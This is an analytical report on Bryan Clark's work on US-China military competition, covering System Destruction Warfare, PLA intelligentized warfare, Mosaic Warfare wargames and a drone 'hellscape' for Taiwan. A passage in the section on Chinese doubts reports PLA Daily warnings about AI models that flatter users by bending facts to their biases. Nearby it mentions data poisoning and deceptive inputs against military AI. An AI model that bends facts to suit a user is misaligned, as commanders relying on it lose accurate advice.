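# Bryan Clark on the US–China Competition in Military AI and Autonomy

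## Who is Bryan Clark, and how does Clark read China's military challenge?

Bryan Clark is an American defense analyst who writes on naval operations, electronic warfare, uncrewed systems and the military competition between the United States and China. He is a senior fellow at Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and directs its Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. According to his Hudson Institute biography, *Bryan Clark*, he served in submarines as an enlisted sailor and then as an officer, retired from the Navy in 2008, and later ran a strategy group for the chief of naval operations, the service's top admiral. From 2013 to 2019 he worked at another think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. There he led studies for the Office of the Secretary of Defense; the Office of Net Assessment, which compared American forces with those of rivals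 over the long term; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology.

Clark wrote much of this work with co-authors, most often Dan Patt, also a senior fellow at Hudson. Clark, Patt and Harrison Schramm wrote a study of AI and autonomy in 2020, and in March 2026 Clark, Crone and Patt published *The Quick and the Dead*, a report on how fast armed forces learn. Clark also wrote a 2020 plan for the US fleet with Timothy Walton and Seth Cropsey. Some of these ideas have reached official policy. A US Navy summary of its strategy from February 2026 includes the line "Derived from Clark and Patt." The Pentagon is a regular customer for this research and also the main object of its criticism.

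### The basic terms

Clark's account of China starts from precision-strike warfare, the American way of fighting since the late Cold War. For most of the twentieth century, an air force had to drop many unguided bombs to destroy a bridge because most would miss. Guided weapons reduced the number needed. American forces combined them with stealth aircraft and data links that let one unit hit targets another had found, and used them together against Iraq in Operation Desert Storm in 1991.

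A precision weapon is one part of a sequence called the kill chain. A satellite or drone has to find the target, a network has to pass on its position, someone has to decide to attack, a launcher has to fire, and a sensor has to check the result. If the enemy jams the network or hides the target, even a good missile is useless. This is why Clark is interested in electronic warfare, the fight over radio signals and radar.

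Gray-zone operations are coercive acts too limited to justify a military response. For example, China's coast guard and militia vessels can crowd a neighbor's ships away from a disputed reef for months without any one day's actions looking like the start of a war.

Robotic and autonomous systems are uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles, and they differ widely in how much they do alone. An operator steers the simplest drone boat by radio while watching a camera feed, so jamming the radio ends the attack. A more capable boat follows a route by itself and needs a person only near the target. In the most autonomous systems, software recognizes the target and picks the approach within limits a commander set beforehand. Clark usually discusses all of these together, but the differences matter in a war with China, where radio links would be among the first things attacked.

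### Why Clark thinks American dominance has ended

Clark's argument begins with the spread of commercial technology. In "Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare," an April 2026 episode of the electronic-warfare association podcast *From the Crow's Nest*, Clark said that a precision strike now requires digital communications, computer processing, satellite links, digital sensors and software-defined radios. The telecommunications and computer industries developed these for civilian customers, and almost anyone can buy them. So precision strike, once an American monopoly, has become, as Clark and colleagues put it, a baseline part of every armed force.

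Clark prefers to draw evidence from weak opponents such as the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that attacked Red Sea shipping with drones and missiles. Clark told From the Crow's Nest that American commanders did not really know what kill chains the Houthis could assemble until the attacks began. The Navy at first used up a great many of the expensive interceptors it kept for high-end enemies. It shifted only later toward electronic warfare, guns and cheaper defenses that it could sustain.

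Iran is the larger example. During the 2026 war, American forces struck thousands of targets over several weeks, but Clark says Iran could still close the Strait of Hormuz with uncrewed systems and small-scale precision strikes on ships. JED's *How Adaptation Defines Modern Military Competition* (2026), a trade-magazine summary of the interview, more cautiously describes Iran as keeping the ability to *threaten* the strait. Clark's point holds even if Iran could only threaten the strait, because shipowners and their insurers may avoid a strait that is dangerous but still open.

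But these cases show only that a poor force can make a narrow waterway dangerous to use and that bombing may not stop it, not that American dominance has ended everywhere. In both, merchant ships had to come within the shooter's range. Around Taiwan, the Chinese invasion fleet would have to cross the water, and Clark accepts that Taiwan, if it chose to keep fighting, could use the same technology to draw China into a long war. Cheap precision weapons therefore favor whoever is defending a nearby piece of sea, or denying it to others, rather than China in particular.

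Size and location turn this into a Chinese advantage. In *Airpower for the Post-Dominance World*, a 2025 memo on the US Air Force, Clark and Patt write that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have the world's largest navy and rocket force and the largest air force in Asia. The PLA's longer-range ballistic missiles can reach well beyond the first island chain, the line formed by Japan, the Philippines and Indonesia. American aircraft would have to fly from bases inside that range. Clark and Patt cite a wargame in which the PLA destroyed between 200 and 500 American aircraft in about three weeks, nearly 90 percent of them on the ground. They add that a president who expected such losses might decline to defend Taiwan.

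In *Use “Hedge Forces” to Break the Pentagon’s Force-Structure Death Spiral* (2024), Patt and Clark call China a "home team" because it can concentrate on the Western Pacific, while American forces also have to cover Europe, the Middle East and the rest of the world. Costs also favor China. In *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a December 2025 article for *Sea Power* magazine, Clark compares a $20 million ballistic missile with a $3 billion destroyer. An attacker could fire a hundred such missiles at one destroyer and, if it sank, still have spent less than the ship cost. Clark and Patt argue elsewhere that, across the whole theater, China can add targets faster and more cheaply than American forces can create effective shots at them.

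Clark argues that China's military growth has also reshaped the American force. After the Cold War, the Navy could size its fleet for a war over Taiwan and have enough left for any other job. As the PLA grew, the Taiwan mission took more and more of the budget. In the early 2020s the Navy began to retire, or buy more slowly, the ships and aircraft that mattered less in that war. The Air Force cut non-stealthy fighters, while the Army and Marine Corps gave up helicopters and artillery to pay for missiles. Clark calls the resulting force a "one-trick pony," too small to dominate every region and ill-suited to most of the Navy's day-to-day work.

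Patt and Clark argue that the purchase price of new ships and aircraft is a smaller problem than crewing, operating and maintaining them. Those costs rise with each generation, at a time when the services struggle to recruit and shipyards run late. In 2024 the Pentagon was planning, for the second year running, to retire more ships and aircraft than it bought. Many analysts want Congress to spend more. Patt and Clark instead propose keeping a general-purpose force for ordinary work and adding hedge forces, which are specialized and mostly uncrewed units for the rare extreme case.

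This argument relies heavily on one statistic that is weaker than it looks. Using deployment records from 1943 to 2010, Clark and Patt find that American air forces fought at peak intensity for about 5 percent of the period, chiefly in the Second World War. They conclude that a force built for Taiwan may be unable to handle the other "95 percent of situations." But the 5 percent is a share of time, not of situations, and Clark applies what are mainly Air Force data to the Navy. The records do support a more modest claim, that peak demand is rare and a force built only for it will spend most of its life doing something else.

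### System Destruction Warfare

Clark uses a Chinese concept, System Destruction Warfare, to explain how the PLA would try to win. He describes it in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a 2021 chapter for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The goal is to disable the networks, sensors and command links that hold an enemy force together. PLA units would jam or strike the opponent's sources of information while feeding in false data, so that commanders no longer understand what is happening. Meanwhile, military and paramilitary forces would isolate or attack targets, taking care not to give Washington a pretext for large-scale retaliation.

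Suppose China used this approach against a small island held by an American ally. Satellite links fail, radar tracks appear that may not be real, and coast guard ships surround the island without firing. The American commander still has an intact fleet but no good options, because a light response might fail and a heavy one would start a war over an incident that nobody can see clearly.

Clark calls the Chinese concept decision-centric because the attacker targets the opponent's ability to choose, and can achieve its goals without wearing down the opponent's ships and aircraft. He contrasts this with attrition, where a force wins by destroying the other side's means to fight, and groups Russia's "New Generation Warfare" with the Chinese concept. But he says leaders will probably turn to attrition when their government's survival is at stake, and the toughness and firepower of individual units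 may then matter as much as information.

"Decision-centric" is Clark's term, not the PLA's, and the chapter also applies it to Mosaic Warfare, the DARPA concept he favors as the American remedy. He may therefore be reading his own theory into the PLA's plans. His account of PLA thought is also partly secondhand, since he cites a 2018 study by Jeff Engstrom of the RAND Corporation for the Chinese concept. Still, he does explain why the PLA would think this way. He told From the Crow's Nest that the PLA expects the American military to fight roughly as it did in Desert Storm, with satellites and networks guiding precision attacks over a wide area, and that it built its own forces to undermine such a military. The links between the parts of a force like that are an obvious target.

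The same reading leads Clark to worry about slow confrontations as well as invasions. In his *Forbes* commentary *The Pentagon Needs To Rethink Its Worst-Case Scenarios Against China And Russia*, he urged planners to give more weight to long blockades, quarantines of islands and sustained gray-zone campaigns. American forces, built for a major war, are disproportionate to such episodes. In *A Requiem for Dominance*, a 2023 Hudson Institute public discussion, he said he saw little evidence that China was about to invade Taiwan. He complained that the Pentagon's focus on stopping an invasion left Beijing free to gain ground in the meantime.

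The *Forbes* piece also contains a judgment that aged badly. Clark suggested that the war in Ukraine, then still a limited conflict in the east of the country, might be a better guide for planners than a Russian tank invasion of Latvia. In February 2022, Russia sent tanks toward Kyiv. It chose a large war of attrition when its government's survival was not in question, which is not what the 2021 chapter would lead a reader to expect.

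### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls future war shaped by AI, autonomy and large-scale data processing "intelligentized warfare." *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that Chinese doctrine divides modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplies ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization links them through networks and adds guided weapons, and intelligentization adds AI to sensing, command and weapons.

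In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) identifies the turning point as the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's National Defense University that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers and describe intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping. According to Bresnick, however, the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and deliberately kept its definitions vague.

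Chinese authors' expectations are clearer. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that they expect human officers and AI to share command decisions as a matter of course. Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* All had appeared in 2023 in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization. Takagi counted 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on "cognitive domain operations" (using tailored messages and disinformation to change what people think and feel) and 10 on battlefield awareness.

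Some of those writers expect AI's role in command to grow in stages. It first helps officers by finding comparable cases in military history, later drafts whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and eventually dominates decisions from planning through combat. Others describe swarms of simple drones that act together like a flock of birds, or unmanned weapons that lie hidden in the deep sea and attack ships from below.

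Clark says almost none of this. He seldom uses the term, and he and Patt give it only a short paragraph in the 2025 Air Force memo. They describe AI-enabled software that sorts sensor data quickly so that PLA commanders can work out courses of action and plans of fire, often with the help of AI tools. All of this relies on China's growing network of satellites. The result is a faster headquarters, with no cognitive operations, swarms or machine that takes over command. This narrow description is sensible, but Clark and Patt also write as if the PLA were already organizing its forces around the concept, which is a firmer claim than the specialist literature supports.

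### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese authors are often less sure of all this than American ones. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and defense-industry engineers and civilian academics wrote most of the rest. Most authors thought the United States was ahead.

They complain that some PLA data is still on paper and that the services struggle to share the rest. They say there is little combat data to train AI on because China has not fought a war in over four decades, and that exercises lack the scale and intensity to replace it. They consider Chinese sensors inferior to the best foreign ones and doubt that data links would carry enough traffic in a major war. They also distrust AI systems that cannot explain their recommendations, and fear that an enemy could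 corrupt the training data or fool the software with deceptive inputs.

Bresnick is cautious about this evidence because civilian authors may not know about secret programs, officers may not be free to discuss them, and censorship shapes what gets published. Some of the criticism is also out of date, since AI models are no longer limited to narrow tasks with clear boundaries. The objections about data and sensors have held up better, because a better model does not create combat records or improve sonar.

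The worries continued after 2022. The writers Takagi read knew that unmanned weapons might escape control or start a war by accident, but they wanted to go ahead anyway. They argued that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. They also argued that AI might make the problems of conventional war disappear, just as the motor car ended old London's horse manure problem, which nobody had solved. Takagi finds this unpersuasive and compares it with the belief in the 1920s that bombers alone could win wars. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), an Indian assessment, argues more bluntly that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience, which may hide deeper trouble in training and in cooperation between the services.

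The argument has sharpened in 2026. Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news report, describes an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's army engineering university. Zhu wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In July, Xi had called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that *PLA Daily* can keep its long-standing promise to officers that AI won't replace commanders.

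PLA Daily keeps printing warnings about AI. In June it called for action against models that bend the facts to suit the user's biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. That flaw would be a problem in any headquarters, and more so in a system where information already moves slowly and not very cleanly, as the retired American intelligence chief Mike Studeman said at the 2023 Hudson Institute discussion. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a November PLA Daily article on AI-assisted command, argues that AI has not removed uncertainty from command but hidden it in every link of the chain.

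Clark's case for the end of American dominance still mostly stands, because it depends on missiles, ships and distance. The PLA does not need sophisticated software to hit a fixed target such as an air base on Okinawa. The gaps that Clark and Patt identify in the PLA's combat experience and global logistics also overlap with Chinese authors' own assessments. However, the PLA is trying to narrow the gap in combat experience by studying other countries' wars, as *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) shows for Ukraine.

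Several authors Bresnick cites admit that the PLA has difficulty detecting ships at sea, telling warships from merchant traffic in crowded waters, and combining radar, optical and sonar data into one picture. Clark's claim that the PLA could hold an American fleet at a distance assumes that the PLA can do these things under attack, while an opponent jams its sensors and feeds it false targets.

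## Can American AI and autonomy offset Chinese numbers?

In 2020 and 2021, Clark's answer to Chinese numbers was to make American forces harder for an enemy to understand. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) argues that better versions of today's ships and aircraft won't restore the American lead. It proposes decision-centric warfare, which aims to win mainly by making better and faster decisions than the enemy and disrupting the enemy's decisions, rather than by destroying its forces. DARPA's Mosaic Warfare concept, one way to fight like this, combines many small crewed and uncrewed units under a human commander, who uses AI to help control them.

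The authors think this would also deter better than firepower. A government facing a force built for attrition can build more and better weapons until it expects to win, but it would have a much harder time deciding what to buy against a force that might attack in a hundred different ways. The authors admit that confusion can backfire. Enemy leaders might mistake an unreadable American deployment for the start of an attack and strike first, and allies might mistake it for a lack of resolve.

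### Smaller units in more combinations

A modern destroyer carries its own radar, command center and weapons. It is so expensive that the Navy can buy only a few and has to protect each one, which limits the risks a commander can take. Clark and colleagues would replace a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels. In the air, one crewed fighter could direct a group of drones and long-range missiles. Each small unit would do only one or two jobs and be cheap enough to lose.

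Simple units are also easier to update. The F-22 took about 30 years to develop, and in that time Moscow fielded six generations of the air defenses the fighter was supposed to beat.

The proposal leaves most of the existing force in place. Small craft often lack the range to reach a distant war and have no crew to make repairs, so larger ships would carry and support many of them. For their wargames, the authors assumed that the Pentagon would spend about $100 billion on small units by 2035, out of roughly $2.3 trillion for all procurement.

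The variety is meant to create dilemmas, situations in which every choice the enemy has looks bad. Ordinary combined-arms warfare already does this on a small scale. Troops who gather behind defenses to stop a ground attack become an easy target for aircraft, but if they scatter to hide from them, they can no longer stop the ground attack. A mosaic force would create many such dilemmas at once and keep changing them before the enemy could regroup.

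Clark and colleagues assume that satellites and commercial sensors will let both sides see almost everything, so they focus on making it harder for the enemy to work out what the units it sees are for, rather than on hiding them. Clark calls the result an "optionality advantage," which means having more usable courses of action than the opponent. Hudson Institute's *JADC2 May Be Built to Fight the Wrong War* applies the idea to China, arguing that more options make American commanders more likely to find a good one quickly and give PLA commanders more to prepare for.

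A hypothetical example shows where the extra options come from. A commander with three identical ships can send one, two or three of them, which makes 3 force packages. A second commander, with four sensor craft, four missile craft and four jammers, can send from zero to four of each type. That gives five choices per type and 5 × 5 × 5 − 1 = 124 packages, leaving out the one in which nothing sails. The second commander also keeps many options after a loss. If the enemy sinks one sensor craft, 4 × 5 × 5 − 1 = 99 packages remain, compared with 2 if it sinks one of the first commander's three ships.

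But if a strike needs at least one sensor craft and one missile craft, only 80 of the 124 packages (4 × 4 × 5) can carry one out. Many of those are nearly the same, since an enemy would probably respond to three jammers much as it would to four. All 80 may also share a weakness, such as reliance on a single radio link or refueling ship. The count also understates what the three large ships can do, because each of them can find targets, shoot, jam and defend itself.

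### Human command with machine control

An ordinary planning staff could not keep up with so many combinations. Clark and colleagues therefore want the commander to decide what to do and software to work out how to do it. They call this human command and machine control.

Suppose the commander wants to destroy a coastal radar. The order gives the location, deadline, priority, acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software checks which units are in radio contact, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. The software then runs a kind of auction, in which each unit "bids" according to its position, equipment and condition, much as a ride-hailing app matches passengers with drivers. It builds one or more complete plans from the best bids. The commander picks one, or changes the order and tries again.

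Software can test far more combinations than a staff can, so it may find plans that no officer would think of. An odd plan can be the better choice even if it looks slightly less likely to work, because the enemy won't expect it. The authors expect commanders to check these proposals closely at first and to trust them more as the software builds a record. They concede that a commander who keeps rejecting plans will lose some of the speed that justifies the system.

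### The 2020 wargames

The main evidence for the concept comes from three wargames described in the 2020 study. All were set in 2035, and none was about Taiwan. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, they had to weaken a network of radars, missiles, aircraft and air defenses in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

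Two American teams played each scenario separately, with forces of about equal total capability. The traditional team had the force the Pentagon was already planning and made its plans by hand. On the mosaic team, a command cell set the strategy, and three planning cells each controlled a third of the small units. Each planning cell used a simplified version of the control software, which offered three plans per turn. An account of the games published by INFORMS (2019), a professional society for operations research, describes this software as a heuristic (a set of practical rules) and "not a true AI." The 2020 study does not identify the players but mentions that some returned for the third game.

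The organizers counted the possible kill chains in each force package and called this number its complexity. They also recorded how many separate actions each team started per turn, planning times, losses, and how far each attacking force outmatched its target.

The mosaic team did better on nearly all of these. In the third game, at least three-quarters of its packages were more complex than at least three-quarters of the traditional team's. It planned faster and more consistently because its players started from drafts they considered "85 percent solutions." It opened with many risky attacks across the region, massed its forces against the main missile sites, and then spread out again to stop the enemy from rebuilding. It reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases.

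The traditional team tried a similar opening, but it suffered losses it could not absorb, switched to one operation at a time, and never reached its objectives. The mosaic team lost more units, but they were mostly small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

These results provide little evidence about the central claim, that variety confuses enemy commanders, because the organizers scripted the enemy's moves and adjusted them when they thought it necessary. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and call for new games with a live opponent.

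The comparison between the teams has problems too. The complexity score, like the count of 124 packages, is higher for a force with many parts, so the mosaic team was almost certain to win on that measure. That team also had more players, who could plan more actions, and only it had planning software. The games therefore cannot separate the benefit of small units from the benefit of faster planning. In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions simply by leaving more details to subordinates.

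The authors also report that players quickly came to trust the software. But players who disliked a plan could not write their own. They could only change the order and run the software again. To compare plans, they relied on a single score provided by the organizers, even though it did not truly measure a force's capability.

Finally, the games assumed that engineers had already solved the hardest problems, which were supplying scattered units, keeping them in contact, and building the AI and autonomous vehicles. Each scenario lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so the organizers could mostly avoid the issue of resupply. A war over Taiwan would severely test those assumptions. Guam, the nearest large base on US soil, is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan.

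DARPA sponsored the study, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that promoted Mosaic Warfare. Clark and his coauthors were still fairly careful, and wrote that their research was not intended to prove that the concept would give the United States a lasting advantage. Clark was less careful a year later, when his 2021 chapter cited the games as evidence of faster decisions without repeating these limits. The games support the more modest conclusion that players with ready-made plans and expendable units will try more things at once.

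### Cut off from headquarters

The American military expects junior officers to use their own initiative when they lose contact with their superiors, a practice it calls mission command. Clark thinks this will become harder as forces spread out. A junior officer in charge of a dozen drone boats lacks the planning staff an admiral has. Under pressure, that officer will probably fall back on habit or textbook tactics, which the PLA has had years to study. Planning software on board could do some of a staff's work by showing which units are still in contact and suggesting several ways to use them. Hudson Institute's *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* argues that such tools are already useful in unfinished form.

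For the same reason, Clark thinks connecting units to one another is not enough. The Pentagon's effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), had concentrated on communications. But each new connection adds possible plans, and a staff that can't review them in time will go back to doctrine, which could leave a fully connected force as predictable as the old one.

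A universal network would also be hard to build. In Acquisition Talk's 2020 podcast *JADC2 and decision-centric warfare with Dan Patt and Bryan Clark*, Patt pointed out that Link 16, a military data link, was about 40 years old and still missing from some Air Force aircraft. He preferred software that translates between systems when they need to exchange data. Clark, Patt and Schramm had already rejected a secure worldwide network in a 2019 article. They wanted units to rely on short-range links and use long-distance ones only when available.

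### What if China builds drones too?

Chinese factories already make most of the world's small civilian drones, and PLA authors write about swarms. By moving to cheap, expendable units, the United States could be choosing the kind of competition China is best placed to win.

Clark and colleagues reply that a force gains more advantage from how it combines its units than from how many it has. They describe the PLA as a collection of systems that fit together in relatively fixed ways, which a more flexible force could exploit. Patt told Acquisition Talk that the United States should build on its commanders' initiative and on the differences between its services. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about China's "highly centralized" command (CNAS 2021). Clark said in 2021 that drones were already well funded and that new money should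 go mainly into command software.

If Chinese officers do have less freedom to improvise, more drones won't automatically give them more options. But the 2020 study also says that China and Russia rely more than the United States does on modular equipment with limited functions, which may help them adopt new technology. The authors recommend a similar approach for the Pentagon. The study doesn't answer what would happen if an enemy fielded its own mosaic force, but suggests exploring this in later games.

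The reply also works better for a short war than a long one. The mosaic team won while losing more units than its rival, and a force that fights this way has to keep replacing its losses. Clark thinks a war over Taiwan could last a long time. After the first few months, the number of drones each side could build might matter more than how cleverly it used the first ones.

### Jamming and false data

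A second objection is that AI-assisted command depends on radio links and accurate data, both of which System Destruction Warfare targets. Clark and colleagues have a good answer on jamming. They would have commanders control whichever units they can reach, whereas the military now decides who should command whom and then tries to build a network to match. If jamming splits a force, the software would divide it into cells, each with its own commander and a copy of the software. Messages could pass from one unit to the next by several routes. During a blackout, each cell would use its own sensors and AI models to predict what the other cells were doing, and the cells would exchange information when contact returned.

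CNAS would go further and make this a goal. It wants American forces to practice fighting with damaged networks while doing comparable damage to Chinese ones, and thinks the PLA would cope less well. The wargames only weakly support this. They included some jamming but assumed that at least one unit in each force could still report to its commander occasionally.

False data is a harder problem than jamming because the commander may not realize that anything is wrong. If the PLA planted decoys that looked like a missile battery, the software could quickly produce several otherwise sound plans for attacking them. The commander would also misjudge the enemy's strength, since that estimate would rely on the same false data.

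Clark and colleagues rely here on human checks, so they want the software to explain each plan, for example with a map of the proposed movements and the role of each unit. They also note that machine-learning models are hard to trace back to their data and that little real data exists to train them on electronic warfare. A person may spot a bad plan from its explanation but won't spot a false target if the map behind it is wrong. In the wargames, the players mostly accepted the software's suggestions.

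Writers in *PLA Daily* worry about the same weakness in their own forces. A modelling study published by the Republic of Agora (2025) found that flexible, AI-assisted staffs withstood PLA disruption best. It too concluded that success depends on officers who can check the software's advice and take over when networks fail. Training such officers takes years, and those who rely on the software every day may get little practice working without it.

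### The American lead in AI

Clark's later case depends more explicitly on American technology. In April 2026 he told From the Crow's Nest that the United States "definitely has a lead" over China in AI, in how companies develop and release software, and in the virtual environments the gaming industry has produced. The military could use those environments to test new tactics and combinations of weapons.

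Clark was still right about AI models at the end of the year. The strongest public models came from American companies, but the best Chinese ones were only months behind.

A lead of a few months means little if the Pentagon takes years to deploy a model. The PLA can also do a great deal with a slightly worse model, since sorting radar tracks or planning a drone's route may not need the best one. Clark and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI and the other tools of modern warfare are "globally available." That makes the American lead sound much less secure than it did on the podcast a month later.

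Comparing models also doesn't test Clark's other two claims. He said the lead was visible in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but neither was a contest with Chinese software. His stronger claim may be that American companies are very good at releasing, testing and updating software. The armed forces would still have to learn to do the same, and by 2026 Clark's main subject was how quickly they learn.

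Clark acknowledges that the lead also carries a risk. Most of this technology runs in commercial data centers, probably in the United States. If the military depends on them in a war, China could treat them as targets.

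## How would Clark deter an attack on Taiwan?

A government can try to deter an attacker by convincing it that an attack would fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening harm far greater than any gain (deterrence by punishment). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in the Taiwan Strait* (2023), these definitions have hardly changed since the late 1950s. Over Taiwan, denial would mean sinking enough ships that the PLA could not land and supply an army. Punishment might mean ruinous sanctions or, at the extreme, nuclear retaliation.

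Clark doubts that the United States can rely on military defense or nuclear threats to deter an attack on Taiwan. In the 2021 paper *To Deter China, Relearn The Lost Art of Dissuasion*, he and Patt argued that American forces might soon be unable to stop Beijing from overpowering Taiwan. They also thought Chinese leaders would not believe a threat to answer a conventional attack on an ally with nuclear weapons.

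Clark and his coauthors prefer what they call dissuasion, a long effort to make an attack look like a bad choice well before a crisis. It raises the harm Chinese leaders expect from an attack, lowers the gain they expect and, above all, makes them less sure that their plans would work. A leader who thinks an invasion has an 80 percent chance of success may order it, but waiting looks better if the leader can't tell whether the chance is 80 percent or 40.

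### Working on Beijing's confidence

In 2023, Patt and Clark urged the Pentagon to stop using denial as its guiding idea. They complained that it designs its budgets to persuade American officials and Congress, rather than leaders in Beijing, that an invasion would fail. Buying enough weapons to sink 350 ships in 72 hours might only produce a larger version of the force the PLA already plans against. Losses on that scale could also push a nuclear-armed opponent to escalate, so an American president might hesitate to inflict them, which would make the threat less credible.

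Patt and Clark also point out that Russia invaded Ukraine despite the risk of denial or punishment. This is weak evidence about denial, such as a threat to sink an invasion fleet, because Washington had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine. It is better evidence about threatened sanctions.

Clark and Patt propose replacing denial with a continuous cycle of probing, watching the reaction and adjusting. For example, American forces might reveal a new jammer during an exercise near Taiwan. Analysts would then use machine-learning tools, like those that target online advertising, to see whether PLA units changed their radar habits or flight patterns. A strong reaction would suggest that the jammer threatens something the PLA depends on, and the next exercise could build on that. Many of these probes would target System Destruction Warfare by spoiling the PLA's picture of the battlefield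 or showing that American units can fight without long-distance communications.

Clark and Patt consider measurement the most important part, since without it the campaign might impress American commanders more than Chinese ones. It is also the hardest part, because sensors can record a PLA radar crew's actions but not Xi Jinping's confidence. A change in radar habits might reflect fear among China's leaders or only a competent local commander, and the PLA could stage a reaction to mislead the analysts.

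The Foreign Policy Research Institute study uses "dissuasion" differently, to mean persuading Beijing that it doesn't need force because peaceful unification remains possible. The study argues that if Chinese leaders decide war is the only way left to unify, they will attack despite the uncertainty and the losses. Clark and Patt also want to steer Beijing toward less violent options, but nearly all their practical measures aim to make the violent ones look worse.

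Clark's own work on Australia adds to this doubt. In *Pickets, Pouncers, and Protectors*, Clark and Byrd (2025) recommend that Australia deter attacks by threatening unacceptable losses or delay, since it can't afford outright denial. They think this could work because an attacker would have little at stake there and could give up without losing face. They also warn that defenders often underestimate the losses an aggressor will accept. By the same reasoning, the strategy is less promising for Taiwan, because the Chinese Communist Party regards the island as part of China and would have much more at stake.

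### A core fleet with hedge forces

Hedge forces are the main new military tool in Clark's plan. He would size the Navy's core fleet, made up mostly of today's crewed ships and aircraft, for everyday work and for campaigns as large as Desert Storm. Hedge forces would cover what he calls the 5 percent of problems that would overstretch the core fleet, though the 5 percent is a share of time.

Each hedge force would stay at allied bases near the fight it was built for, separate from the ships that rotate through the region. A ship based in California spends much of its life in transit, training or repair, so the Navy needs several to keep one in the region. A force that stays in place needs fewer units. Clark also expects an attacker to take such a force more seriously because it could respond quickly, and "potentially automatically." An automatic response is dangerous because it leaves less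 time to find out whether a large Chinese exercise is really an invasion.

Clark wants specialized units that can wait for years, so he favors mostly uncrewed systems, which cost less to buy and much less to maintain. In 2024, Patt and Clark estimated that buying and owning a viable hedge force for Taiwan would cost about as much as two of the Navy's planned next-generation destroyers or one next-generation attack submarine. In *A New Strategic Concept Could Be Useful in the US Military's Defense*, Clark and former secretary of state Mike Pompeo said the Pentagon could field such a force within a year by expanding existing drone projects.

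According to Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), the savings would let the Pentagon keep troop formations, amphibious ships and aircraft that matter less in a Taiwan invasion but are essential elsewhere. Pompeo and Clark give the example of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, when the Navy and Marines could not send help because too few amphibious ships were available. Clark would build other hedge forces to track Russian submarines between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and to defend Red Sea shipping against drones.

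### The sequence in the Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take command of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, was already promoting a similar plan in early 2024. He wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones and turn it into a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet.

Clark's plan begins with drones, which would act as a mobile minefield in narrow "kill boxes" along Taiwan's coast. Small aircraft would circle until they found a ship to dive into, explosive boats would ram hulls at the waterline, and underwater vehicles would set off charges beneath them. Many of the ships they hit would stay afloat, but a transport with a wrecked bridge or propeller can hold up the ships behind it.

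The drones would also help the Americans find targets. To protect the transports, Chinese escorts would have to switch on their radars and fire, which would give away their positions. American forces could then attack the escorts with long-range missiles and torpedoes.

Clark writes that the hellscape "cannot stop an invasion alone." Aircraft, submarines and surface ships would still have to destroy the invasion fleet and its escorts, but surface ships would struggle to get within range and survive. For the early fighting, Clark would therefore replace the surface ships with a second hedge force of submarines and uncrewed missile vessels from the Navy's Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC) program.

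Clark and Patt argued for Hudson Institute in 2024 that the drones need no advances in AI. Transports are slow and the kill boxes are small, so existing software can find and attack ships there without human help once someone has programmed the rules of engagement. A drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam but may be easy to fool. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a 2026 study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to surround its amphibious ships with decoys and militia boats that give off false radio and heat signals. China also plans to carry supplies on civilian ships. A drone that attacks anything in its box might waste itself on a fishing boat or hit a neutral merchant ship.

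The long-range missiles have a different problem because, as Clark and Patt note, American ships and aircraft 500 miles or more from Taiwan would have to find and hit the fleet, perhaps with little warning, while the PLA attacked their sensors and networks. A Chinese escort that turns on its radar is easier to find, but an American sensor still has to pick up the signal and a message has to reach a launcher in time.

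### What the Hudson wargames found

The largest of the three planned MASC vessels would carry 16 missiles. Clark says Hudson's wargames and modeling favor uncrewed launchers with 16 to 32. A vessel with fewer often can't get through a target's defenses alone, so several have to attack together, which is difficult when jamming cuts them off from one another. A vessel with more is larger and easier to find, may not have time to fire all its missiles before it comes under attack, and is valuable enough for the enemy to fire several salvos at.

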